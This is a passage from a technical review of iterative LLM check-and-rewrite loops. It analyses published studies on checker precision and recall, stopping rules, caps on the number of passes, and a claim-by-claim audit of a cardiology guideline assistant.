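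Jin and colleagues observed this with their medical image questions. Over five turns of checking and correction, an ordinary check wrongly accepted an answer in 87.7% of the cases that had started out wrong. Their narrower check for a single visible detail reduced this to 42.7%. Its main benefit was that fewer wrong answers were approved and carried into later turns. It didn't lead to large gains from repeated correction.

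#### A news system that rarely edits

A cautious checker can make a loop finish quickly without correcting much, as in Multi-source Evidence Consensus Verification (MECV), a system by Xie and Ni. They tested it on 100 news summaries, of which 43 agreed with their articles and 57 contained a planted error, such as a changed name, date or quantity.

Most runs finished in one or two of the three allowed passes. A separate entailment model then compared the summaries with correct reference versions and estimated the probability of a contradiction. For the summaries with planted errors, the average probability fell only from 72% to 69%.

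The 43 correct summaries scored 2 on this scale, so fully repairing a faulty summary should lower its score by about 70 points. Two or three full repairs would be enough to produce the average fall of three points across the 57 faulty summaries, so the system's repair rate was very low. Its spoil rate was also very low, since it left all 43 correct summaries unchanged.

Several parts of the design make flags rare:

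- **Averaged votes.** The system flags a claim only if its two models' contradiction scores average more than 0.5. If one model is certain that the claim is wrong (1) and the other sees full support (0), the average is exactly 0.5. One model can't trigger a correction alone.
- **The threshold.** A planted error may change one word in a claim that is otherwise correct. A model that gives such a claim a middling score, such as 0.4, lets it through.
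- **The shortened source.** The models see only the first 2,000 characters of the article, roughly 300 words. If the correct detail appears later, they have to find it in Wikipedia or web results.

Xie and Ni chose the limit because news articles usually put their main facts first, but a planted error can concern a minor fact. The system also extracts only key claims, up to ten per summary, so it may never check the altered detail. The published scores don't show how many errors each cause accounts for.

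More passes would not have helped much, because a summary with no flags leaves the loop after its first check. Checking the same text again would probably give the same verdict, since the system stores its search results and uses settings that make the models' output as repeatable as possible.

In a second test, Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus, the model that extracts the claims and rewrites the summaries, with Llama 3.3 70B. The system then edited none of the 100 summaries. The two versions scored similarly because the original hardly changed anything either, though Xie and Ni took the similar scores as a sign of robustness. Because they replaced the model for both steps, the result doesn't show whether claim extraction or rewriting prevented the edits.

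Three human evaluators were more favourable, and their average rating for factual reliability on 50 summaries rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. This is hard to reconcile with so few edits. A rise that large would require edits to at least five of the 50 summaries, even if each went from the lowest rating to the highest, and to 9 to 18 of them with more ordinary gains of one or two points.

Xie and Ni suggest lowering the threshold or replacing the models' scores with those of a calibrated entailment model. A builder could also let either model flag a claim and have a third model review the flag. Showing the checker the whole article would be a simpler first step, since most news articles fit easily into a current model's input.

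A high convergence rate, such as the 85% to 95% that Masimov and colleagues report for their cardiology system, is weak evidence of how many errors a loop corrects.

### Text that stops changing

Some loops stop when a new draft is almost identical to the last one. This rule doesn't require a check that finds no errors, but a model can settle on a wrong answer just as easily as on a correct one.

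*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested repeated revision with three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each of 144 sequences, a model revised an answer to an arithmetic, code, explanation or reflection task ten times. Half of the sequences included one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third revision, and the other half had no outside evidence.

Without outside evidence, later revisions changed 55% less text on average than early ones. The drop was 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly, so the answers were settling without getting better. The amount of change was 28% higher after the outside check than just before it.

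DeVilling concludes that models can't make progress by rereading their own text, and suggests that the way they are trained is why. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The models were told to improve their answers without adding new information, which may have reduced the changes they made. The 28% rise is in how much the text changed, not necessarily in its quality. All three models are now old.

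Answers can improve before they stop changing. In *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) had models revise their answers for up to ten rounds on tasks such as making text less toxic. Performance improved and then levelled off, after six rounds on average for toxic text and usually after one round for multiple-choice questions. The models received no outside evidence, but such tasks need little of it, because a model can recognise an insult from the sentence alone, which it can't do for an error such as giving a footbridge's length as 84 metres instead of 48.

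A loop that stops when the text stops changing should still report any claims that are flagged. Looking up new evidence for those claims before stopping also helps. Bronder's experiment supports this lookup more directly than the amount of text that changes does, because extra turns in the experiment helped only when they brought new evidence.

### Loops with formal checkers

Loops behave differently when the checker is a program that tests exact rules. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a loop, called FORGE, for safety-critical software. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes Java code, and other programs convert it into mathematical models of its behaviour. Three formal checkers then test those models for faults, such as a state in which the software gets stuck. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the next version.

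Wei and colleagues tried it on software for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. They ran each case five times, and all 15 runs passed every check within two or three versions. None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed every check. In the 15 runs, no new version failed a check that an earlier version had passed.

In a repeat of the experiment, the model couldn't see the results of the formal checks. It still received error messages about compiling and converting the code, and the loop stopped when those errors were gone. All 15 runs ended with code that failed at least one formal check. The loop stopped too early because the compilation and conversion checks didn't detect the remaining faults.

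Unlike a language model that judges claims, a formal checker doesn't raise random false alarms, so unchanged code that passes once will pass again. Its failure reports are also more precise and often include the sequence of events that leads to the fault, which gives the rewriter something definite to fix.

Formal checkers can reject harmless code. Isabelle rejected one version of a leak-finding robot's software because its final state had no further action defined, even though the robot had finished its task. The language model got the code to pass by adding a step in which the robot stays idle.

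A formal checker can also approve code without testing anything useful. FORGE originally generated some conditions that were always true, so the first version of the code would have passed them immediately. Wei and colleagues replaced these conditions and added an audit to catch any that remained. The proof applies to the mathematical model, but they have not proved that this model always means the same as the Java code.

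*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports similar limits for logic problems. A language model translates each problem into a logic program, a solver runs it, and the language model revises it if something goes wrong. Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. Some runs reached the revision limit without approval because the program still had no solution, failed to compile or timed out, or because the judging model kept rejecting the result. Some approved answers were wrong. A solver can show that an answer follows from the program, but not that the program describes the original problem correctly.

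## Setting the maximum number of passes

A limit on the number of passes guarantees only that the loop ends. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) proves that a loop in which a writer drafts and a critic comments will end, because the round number rises by one each time and the program stops at the limit whatever the draft contains. An earlier version of the project also claimed to prove that the drafts settle on a single answer. Shrivastava withdrew that claim because nothing guarantees that a language model's revisions bring successive drafts closer together.

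The text may still contain errors when the loop reaches the maximum number of passes, and the pseudocode at the start returns the last rewrite unchecked. Checking that rewrite too takes little extra work and gives the program a list of the claims that still fail.

### Caps in published systems

Published loops that work from a source usually allow two to five rounds, but what happens in a round varies. VeReaFine allows up to three searches for evidence before it writes an answer. Rewriting has a separate limit, which the paper gives as one round in its algorithm and two in its description of the implementation.

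*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for staff at a US X-ray facility. When an answer scores badly, the assistant searches the facility's records again with a broader query. *FARSIQA* (2025), a system for questions about Islam, also gathers more evidence in each round. In *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a trained classifier flags doubtful answers, and a language model revises them using the same extract from a database of linked facts, without searching again.

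Three more examples come from tasks other than checking text against a source:

- Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *iTAG*, have a model assign real-world concepts to the points of a cause-and-effect diagram, while another model checks whether each link makes sense.
- Sun, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *iPanda*, have a model write programs that test communication software, and use the error messages to correct them.
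- *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) describes a system that revises code to match a research paper.

| System | Cap | Reason given | Runs that reach the cap without passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phasook and colleagues (clinical answers) | 3 searches, 1 or 2 rewrites | Diminishing returns from rewriting | Not reported |
| Sainju and colleagues (facility records) | 2 | To prevent endless looping | Not reported |
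| *FARSIQA* (religious questions) | 3 | Best balance of quality, cost and speed among caps of 1 to 4 | Not reported |
| Sawczyn and colleagues (linked facts) | 5 | None given with the cap | "A substantial fraction" |
| *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction* (code) | 4 | Best result among 0 to 5 rounds | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues (test programs) | 6 | Few successes came later | At most 19% to 68%, depending on the model |
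| Wang and colleagues (causal diagrams) | 10 | To make sure the loop ends | 0.9% |

A high cap adds few passes if few runs reach it. Wang and colleagues' typical run needed fewer than two rounds. When many runs reach the cap, raising it may not help. In Sawczyn and colleagues' system, the correct answer is sometimes missing from the extract, so further revision cannot supply it. The classifier may also keep flagging a correct answer.

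### Where the gains stop

Sainju and colleagues tested their assistant with and without its corrective loop. The share of claims unsupported by the evidence was 9.4% without the loop and 7.9% with it. In versions that also searched a network of linked facts, those figures were 11.3% and 8.7%. The benchmark has only 50 questions, and both differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the first round from that of the second.

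Other studies measured what each added round contributed when the model worked from source material. *GIER* (2025) tested five rounds of revision on scientific claims. The share of relevant evidence that the model cited rose by 8.3%, 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the first four rounds, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. The accuracy of its verdicts didn't change. On questions about privacy policies, the model found more of the relevant sentences with each round but also included more irrelevant ones. The system allows five rounds, although its results give little reason to go beyond three.

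The first round also brought the largest gain in Sawczyn and colleagues' experiment. The full loop raised the answers' combined precision and recall score by 13.0 to 14.5 points. This is stronger evidence than a drop in the number of flags, because they compared the final answers with known correct ones.

The best cap also depends on the question. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) had a model rank answers produced with caps of one to four rounds. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, the average rank improved from 3.08 with one round to 2.31 with two and 2.18 with three. On simpler trivia questions, the average rank got worse with every added round. Each round brought in new documents, so the gains on harder questions are better evidence for searching again than for rewriting again.

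Extra passes eventually add little, even when the checker is exact. *GraphInstruct* (2026) allowed GPT-4o-mini up to 20 rounds to build networks that met rules a program could test. The gains levelled off after about five rounds, and one type of failure, concerning meaning, hardly changed however many rounds were allowed.

### An experiment where one round was enough

Shrivastava compared stopping rules using questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Each question came with about four passages, some of them irrelevant. The writer and critic both had access to the passages and worked through six rounds. Shrivastava saved every draft and then calculated where each rule would have stopped, so all the rules were compared on the same drafts. Shrivastava used 20 questions to choose the settings and another 60 to produce the results below.

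A judging model scored each draft from 0 to 1. The score combined faithfulness to the passages, relevance to the question, and two measures of how well the passages suited the question.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | – (score 0.670) |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
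| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Stop when the text barely changes | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Combined rule, which also consults the judge | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Choose the best-scoring round afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

One round scored slightly higher than six rounds. The difference may be due to chance, but a statistical test ruled out that one round was worse by more than 0.02. Three rounds had almost the same average score as six, but the scores varied too much to rule out a loss of that size.

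The program was set to end a run early if the critic's comment began with "APPROVED", but this never happened. Either every comment suggested an improvement, or the critic worded its approval differently. The comments also didn't keep the answers short. The correct answer to whether cypress and ajuga are both genera was "no", but the draft grew from 16 words in the first round to 162 in the fourth.

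A stopping rule saves tokens only if its checks use fewer tokens than the rounds it skips. The combined rule stopped earliest of the rules that examine the draft, but it used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds because it called the judge on every round.

#### The apparent value of the best round

Choosing the highest-scoring round afterwards raised the score by 0.115. Shrivastava concludes that a much better draft often exists but that none of the tested rules can find it. Some of the 0.115 gain may come from choosing the highest of several noisy scores.

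If all six drafts were equally good and each score contained an independent random error with a standard deviation of about 0.09, the highest score would still be about 0.115 above the average. The very small p-value for the gain (about 4 × 10⁻¹¹) doesn't rule out random error as the explanation, because the best of the six scores can never be lower than the sixth draft's score. Two of the four measures normally grade the passages, which stay the same from round to round, so changes in those measures would also be noise.

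A fairer test would use one set of scores to choose the best round and another to grade it. Until someone does this, 0.115 is better read as an upper estimate of the possible gain from choosing the right round.

The experiment also used one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as writer, critic and judge. A critic of that size may miss errors that a current model would find, and the judge may miss the same ones. HotpotQA answers are short, so the first draft often contains everything needed. The results justify testing whether a loop needs more than one round, but they don't show that one round is enough for a long report with dozens of claims.

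### More rounds with an unreliable checker

Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, provide clearer evidence that extra rounds can do harm when the checker is unreliable. They tested several correction methods on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, law and other subjects. The models had no source documents to consult. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

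| Rounds | Self-Refine | ProCo | ST CoT | Reflexion with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.8% | 56.6% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 57.4% | 63.7% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 52.5% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 57.4% | 60.1% | 75.5% |

Self-Refine relies on the model's own criticism, ProCo on a question designed to test the answer, and ST CoT on how uncertain the model is. None did noticeably better than the model's ordinary answers, which scored about 64%. With more rounds, Self-Refine and ST CoT got steadily worse, while ProCo hardly changed.

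Reflexion improved because Li and colleagues gave it feedback on whether each answer was right. It therefore kept its correct answers, which makes the spoil rate in the repair-and-spoil model zero. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit because some of the benchmarks consist of yes-or-no questions, where feedback that "yes" is wrong reveals that the answer is "no".

In a separate test, Li and colleagues reversed some of the perfect checker's verdicts at random, and Reflexion's accuracy fell sharply as the share of reversed verdicts grew. This test is better evidence than the table because only the checker changed. A checker that reads source facts should make fewer mistakes than one working from memory, but it is still far from perfect, so a builder should expect less from extra rounds than the last column suggests.

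As a safeguard, the system can keep the old version unless the new one passes the check. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), a study of reasoning problems, this rule gave better results after one round than always accepting the new answer. Second and third rounds added nothing under this rule, and in some settings they made results slightly worse. When the system accepted every new answer, a second round still helped, but a third helped only the smaller of two models.

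### What to return at the cap

A loop that reaches its cap still has to return something. The main options carry different risks:

| Action | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last version | Simple | It may be worse than an earlier version. |
| Return the best version so far | Undoes late damage | The best score may go to a draft that is merely short or lucky. |
| Delete the claims that still fail | Removes persistent errors | It also removes correct claims that the checker keeps misreading. |
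| Mark those claims for the reader | Keeps the content and shows the doubt | Readers may trust the unmarked claims too much. |
| Send the draft to a person | Can settle conflicts between sources | Slow and expensive |

Sun and colleagues' algorithm returns the last program without ever running it. Wang and colleagues' algorithm scores each version before changing it and returns the best one, so it never returns an unchecked version. It also labels the result as a success or failure, so the user can tell how the loop ended.

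Deleting a claim removes its flag, as correcting it does, so the version of a text with the fewest flags is not always the best. Among versions with the same number of flags, the program should prefer the one with the most supported claims. It should also check the chosen version again, since a version can be chosen because the checker missed its errors.

Deleting flagged claims is riskier at the cap than on the first pass, because the easy errors have gone by then and more of the remaining flags may be false alarms that no rewrite can clear. For most readers, a sensible default is to return the best version with its doubtful claims marked. A person should check the draft if a remaining claim concerns something like a drug dose or a legal deadline. Marking doesn't work for synthetic training documents, because the model would learn from the marks too, so it is simpler to discard the document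 and generate another.

### More passes or more checks

A builder can have several checkers examine the same draft before it is rewritten, instead of adding passes. This can take a similar number of model calls. Suppose a draft has 20 claims, the checker needs one call per claim, and splitting the draft into claims and rewriting it take one call each. A pass then takes 22 calls, and a final check, which splits the text again but doesn't rewrite it, takes 21.

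| Plan | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One pass and a final check | 43 |
| Three passes and a final check | 87 |
| Three checks of every claim, one rewrite and a final check | 83 |
| Three passes and a final check, rechecking only changed claims | 35 |

The last row assumes that the first pass changes five claims, the second two, and the third one. That approach is safe only if a program copies the rest of the text unchanged. If the checker judges all 20 claims in a single call, three full passes and a final check take 11 calls, and the plan with three checks takes seven.

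The two approaches also differ in what they catch. Suppose 5 of the 20 claims are wrong, each check catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones, and the checks make independent mistakes:

| Rule | Wrong claims flagged (of 5) | Correct claims flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Three checks, act on any flag | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Three checks, act if at least two agree | 4.5 | 0.4 |

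Running three full passes is much like running several checks and rewriting a claim if any of them flags it. This catches more errors than a single check but also changes more correct claims. Requiring two checkers to agree improves on a single check in both respects. But further passes can find errors in the rewritten text and give the rewriter another chance at a failed repair.

Real checkers share many of their mistakes, as Kohli's panel did, so the gain from voting will be smaller. Running the same model three times may add almost nothing.

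Experiments that compare repeated revision with separate attempts give mixed results. In Sun and colleagues' test of 231 programming tasks, GPT-4o produced 31 working programs with one attempt and one round. Six separate attempts raised this to 89, while six rounds of revision raised it to 182. In each round, the model received an error message from running the program, which gave it new and exact information.

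*Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) compared one round of parallel searches with a revision loop of up to four rounds on matching facts to categories, using the same checker for both. The loop's final accuracy was lower, at 22.6% against 25.5%, and its later rounds replaced 13.8% of the leading candidates without finding more correct ones. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found that a model revising its own answers gained little after the first round, and recommends independent attempts or outside verification instead of further revision.

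These experiments repeated the writing or searching as well as the checking, so they are only indirect evidence about checking one draft several times. They suggest that another pass is worthwhile when it brings new information. If it would only repeat a judgement on the same evidence, it is probably better to use the calls for a second checker from another model family.

### Choosing a cap from pilot data

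Sun and colleagues chose a cap of six rounds after first running the system with a limit of ten. With GPT-4o, 187 of the 195 successes (95.9%) came within six rounds. The share was 92.3% for DeepSeek-V3 but only 78.7% for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the cap cuts off about a fifth of that model's successes. The test is therefore worth repeating when the model changes.

Running a program is a direct test of whether it works. For a text, counting clean checks would show only when the checker stopped objecting, so the pilot needs separate labels:

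1. Collect about 50 drafts like those the system will handle. Keep simple and difficult ones in separate groups, since they may need different caps.
2. Run each draft for up to five passes and save every version. If a draft gets a clean check earlier, carry that version forward. As in Shrivastava's experiment, this allows a comparison of every cap on the same drafts.
3. Have people label the claims in each version as correct or wrong without telling them which pass it came from. Claims that haven't changed need only one label.
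4. Calculate the net gain from each pass.
5. Choose the cap using half of the drafts and confirm it on the other half. If the gain from the last pass disappears, use the lower cap.
6. Examine the drafts that reach the cap. If many do, look for a weak search, conflicting sources or repeated false alarms before allowing more passes.

If a model has to do the labelling, it should be a different model from the checker and should judge each version several times. In *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026), for example, a rewriting step appeared to increase hallucinations in two test cases in one run, but hallucinations had fallen when averaged over five runs. The rewriting also shortened the text, so it covered less of the material in every long case.

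The net gain in step 4 therefore has to include lost content. Let *V* be the value of a correct claim, *C* the cost of a wrong one, and *K* the cost of running the pass. Then

$$\text{net gain} = V \times (\text{change in correct claims}) - C \times (\text{change in wrong claims}) - K.$$

Suppose a pilot with 50 drafts gives these invented totals, and a wrong claim does three times as much harm as a correct one does good (*V* = 1, *C* = 3):

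| Version | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Gain from the pass, before running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | – |
| After one pass | 915 | 55 | 150 |
| After two passes | 910 | 45 | 25 |
| After three passes | 900 | 44 | −7 |

The third pass does more harm than good, even if it costs nothing to run. The second pass is worthwhile if running it on all 50 drafts costs less than the value of 25 correct claims. A builder without pilot data could start with a cap of two passes and a final check, since most of the studies above found little benefit beyond the first few rounds.

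## Auditing a loop: a cardiology system examined claim by claim

A loop's log shows which claims the checker flagged and when the flags disappeared. It can't show how many of those claims were wrong, or how many wrong claims the checker approved. To find that out, people have to label claims themselves. In November 2026, Masimov and colleagues published an unusually thorough audit of this kind, for their system that answers questions about European heart guidelines. It had five steps:

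1. Label every claim that the checker flags on its first pass.
2. Follow each of those claims to the final answer.
3. Repeat the runs to see how stable the results are.
4. Give the same claims to a second checker.
5. Have an expert review some of the approved claims without seeing the verdicts.

### The system and its questions

The source facts came from four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology issued between 2021 and 2025. Of the 160 questions, 100 described a patient from a published case report and 60 asked for facts such as a treatment threshold. A practising internist, one of the paper's three authors, corrected 40 of the questions before approving them all.

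GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory, in six or seven sentences. Masimov and colleagues withheld the guidelines at this stage so that errors would occur naturally, and told the model not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, split the answer into claims and compared each one with five passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the contradicted claims. The loop allowed up to three corrections, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the new version after each one.

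The passages came from one of four search set-ups. The first used large passages, such as a whole table. The second used smaller ones, with a separate passage for each recommendation. The third and fourth also used small passages, but the third searched only the right guideline, and the fourth only the right section of it. Each set-up answered all 160 questions in three separate runs, which gives 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 final answers.

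### Labelling every flag

The checker flagged claims 606 times on the first pass. Many of these flags were for the same claim in another run or set-up, and grouping the repeats left 160 distinct claims (the number of questions is also 160, by coincidence).

| Label | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine error: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
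| Correct according to another source, and not directly contradicted by the guideline | 50 | 18 |
| Follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

Precision was therefore 47% counting every flag and 37% counting each distinct claim once. The figures differ because genuine errors were flagged 4.8 times each on average, and claims flagged by mistake 3.1 times. Accepting every flag as correct would have given an error count about twice as high as the labels support.

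The 37 flags for a different edition are debatable, because a doctor who wants current guidance would call an outdated threshold wrong. Counting these flags as correct raises precision to 53%.

The four set-ups gave similar results:

| Search set-up | Flags | Genuine errors among them | Precision | Distinct errors caught in three runs (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
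| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Restricting the search to the right section did best, but each set-up had about 150 flags, so a six-point difference in precision could easily be chance. The restriction also required knowing which section each question came from, which a user would have to supply or the system would have to guess.

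The internist sorted the 59 genuine errors by type:

| Type of error | Distinct errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold: a wrong cut-off, dose or limit | 25 | 42.4% |
| Strength or logic: for example, "should be considered" becomes "is recommended" | 14 | 23.7% |
| Class or level: a wrong grade for the recommendation or its evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Population: a rule applied to too many or too few patients | 6 | 10.2% |
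| Invented attribution: a cited part of the guideline doesn't contain the statement | 6 | 10.2% |

Most of these errors are small departures from real guidance. They are hard to catch because a passage about the right drug and disease looks like support for the claim even when the claim's number is slightly off.

### Following each claim to the final answer

Masimov and colleagues then traced what the loop did with each distinct claim. The results for the two largest groups were:

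| Outcome | Genuine errors (59) | Correct claims flagged by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after rewriting | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong because of the rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged at the pass cap | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

The loop repaired 64% of the real errors and made 20% of the wrongly flagged claims false. Of the 19 claims that ended with an error introduced by rewriting, 15 had been correct at the start. The rewriter receives the checker's reason along with the flag, so when that reason is wrong, acting on it can introduce an error.

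The loops converged in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the set-up, after 1.30 corrections on average. These rates appear to cover only answers with at least one flag, roughly a quarter of the total, since 96.2% to 98.8% of all final answers had no flags left.

Across the 1,920 final answers, 76 claims were still flagged. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were genuine errors:

- 26 were original errors that the loop had failed to fix;
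- 17 came from the correction itself;
- 3 followed a different edition of the guideline;
- 3 were other new errors.

Correction therefore caused 35% of the known errors in the final answers. The share among all errors could be quite different, because this count leaves out every error the checker approved.

### Repeating the runs

A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors, depending on the set-up. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. More than half of the errors each set-up caught were found in only one of its three runs, and about 12% were found in all three.

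These figures would suggest a very erratic checker only if all three runs started from the same draft, and the paper is not entirely clear on whether they did. One passage describes a single initial answer "once per question", while another refers to one initial answer "within a question and a run". The second wording is more specific and implies a new draft for each run. The labelling method also suggests this, because it used a program to match claims with different wording, which would hardly have been necessary if all the runs had shared one draft and one list of claims.

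When each run uses a new draft, some of the low recall comes from drafts that didn't contain the error. If the writer gives a wrong dose in one draft out of three and the checker catches it, the checker's single-run recall for that error is only one third, even though it missed nothing.

The comparison between search set-ups avoids this problem because all four examined the same draft in each run. If one set-up flagged an error and another never did, the second had examined a draft containing that error and approved it. Each set-up missed 12 to 17 of the 59 errors this way, so some of the inconsistency does come from the search and the checker.

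Masimov and colleagues' advice to run the system three times when recall matters is also weaker because each run writes a new draft. The extra runs cost only cents per question, but a user receives one answer, and flags on two other drafts can't correct an error that occurs only in that one. Checking the same draft three times would make more sense. An auditor can check one saved draft repeatedly to measure how much the checker varies, then repeat the test with new drafts to see how much the writer varies.

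Agreement between set-ups only modestly helped to identify which flags were right. Of the 55 distinct claims that all four set-ups flagged, 31 were errors (56%), compared with 13 of the 50 that only one flagged (26%). Acting only when at least three set-ups agreed would have caught 38 of the 59 errors, with a precision of 51%.

### Adding a second checker

The second checker, GPT-5.4, used the same instructions and passages as the first. It judged all 606 flagged claims and 300 that the first checker had marked as supported. It is a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, but it had also written the answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when checking them.

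| Claims | Second checker rejected | Second checker did not reject |
|---|---|---|
| 284 flags on genuine errors | 234 | 50 |
| 235 flags labelled as checker errors | 113 | 122 |
| 87 flags involving another source or edition | 36 | 51 |
| 300 approved claims | 11 | 289 |

The two checkers agreed on 383 rejections and 289 approvals, or 74.2% of the 906 claims. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called *Cohen's kappa* allows for that:

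$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each checker kept its overall rejection rate but rejected claims at random. With *p*ₒ = 0.742 and *p*ₑ = 0.478, kappa is 0.505. Zero means no more agreement than chance and one means perfect agreement, so this is moderate agreement.

The 74.2% agreement understates how often the checkers would agree in ordinary use, because two thirds of the claims in this test had flags, whereas the system as a whole flagged 606 claims and approved 14,274. Weighting the results to match those proportions raises agreement to about 95%. Kappa stays nearly the same, at about 0.48, because the agreement expected by chance also rises.

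The second checker would be useful as a filter. If the loop rewrote only claims that both checkers rejected, the number of flags would fall from 606 to 383 and precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but the filter would also remove 50 of the 284 flags on genuine errors. It would prevent some of the harm done by rewriting, because the second checker would not have raised 20 of the 44 flags on claims that rewriting made wrong.

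#### When both checkers disagree with the label

Both checkers rejected 113 claims that the human audit had labelled correct. They may have made the same mistake, as language models often do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on 84 confident errors by one model. Three other models judged the same items and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

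Some of the labels may also be wrong. The internist reviewed 62 distinct claims provisionally labelled as genuine errors and reclassified three, but did not confirm the labels for checker errors. The review could therefore only lower the number of genuine errors. If all 113 disputed claims were wrong, the first checker's precision would be 66%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human labels contain mistakes, a checker's measured accuracy is really its agreement with the person who labelled the claims. A second expert could improve this audit most quickly by starting with those 113.

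### Reviewing approved claims blind

The first four steps provide little information about errors that no run flagged. A claim had to be flagged to get on the list of 59 errors, so the four set-ups together necessarily caught all 59. Leaving out the unflagged errors makes recall look better than it is.

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only when a blood test gives a high reading, so they learn little about cancers in men with low readings. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that confirming only the positive results makes a test seem to catch a larger share of cases than it does.

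Lawyers face a similar problem when software selects the documents relevant to a case. They use an *elusion test*, in which people read a random sample of the documents the software left out. ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*.

Masimov and colleagues applied the same idea to the 300 approved claims from the second-checker test. The internist reviewed 100 of them for clinical correctness without seeing either model's verdict:

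| Group | Claims in the sample of 300 | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second checker agreed with the approval | 289 | 89 | 2 |
| Second checker disputed it | 11 | 11 | 3 |

Five of the 100 claims were wrong, but 5% would overstate the error rate, because the review included every disputed claim and less than a third of the others. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11} = 0.0216 + 0.0100 = 0.0316,$$

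or 3.2% of approved claims. Applied to all 14,274, that is about 452 wrong claims. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, or from 95 to 963 claims.

All five errors were close to what the guideline states. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute for an abnormal heart rhythm instead of the guideline's 170. Another set a blood pressure target that wrongly excluded 130. One upgraded a recommendation to the strongest class, and one made a rule about low-risk exercise too broad. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a program comparing numbers and recommendation verbs would have caught four of the five. Such a program might also reject many correct claims, as Hobbs and Hinson's number rule did.

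#### What the estimate implies about the checker

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows that recall follows directly from the error rate among unflagged items, once the overall error rate and the share of flagged items are known. In the cardiology study, the checker caught 284 wrong claims and missed an estimated 452, so its recall was

$$\frac{284}{284+452} = 39\%.$$

Using the ends of the confidence interval gives 23% and 75%. The estimate happens to be close to the single-run recall of 35.6% to 41.2%, but the estimate also counts errors that no run flagged.

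Precision was low partly because errors were rare. Only about 5% of the claims were wrong, so flagging about 2% of the correct ones produced more false alarms than genuine catches.

These estimates are fragile because they depend on five errors found by one doctor, two of which were the same mistake. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that the usual corrections for verification bias work poorly when there are few known misses. The 452 also includes repeats, since a wrong claim approved in all four set-ups is counted four times.

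The sample contained only claims marked as supported. This loop also leaves unverifiable claims in the answer, and nobody reviewed a sample of those. Invented content that the guidelines don't mention would be among those unreviewed claims, so it is only mildly reassuring that the review found no invented clinical content.

The review supports sending disputed claims to a person, since about 27% of them were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. But reviewing all of them would find only about a third of the missed errors, because disputed claims account for 0.0100 of the 0.0316 in the calculation above. Masimov and colleagues overlook this weighting when they suggest that combining the checkers could catch most of the remaining errors. They base the suggestion on the second checker having rejected three of the five and marked another as unverifiable.

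### The 1.7% and the "order of magnitude"

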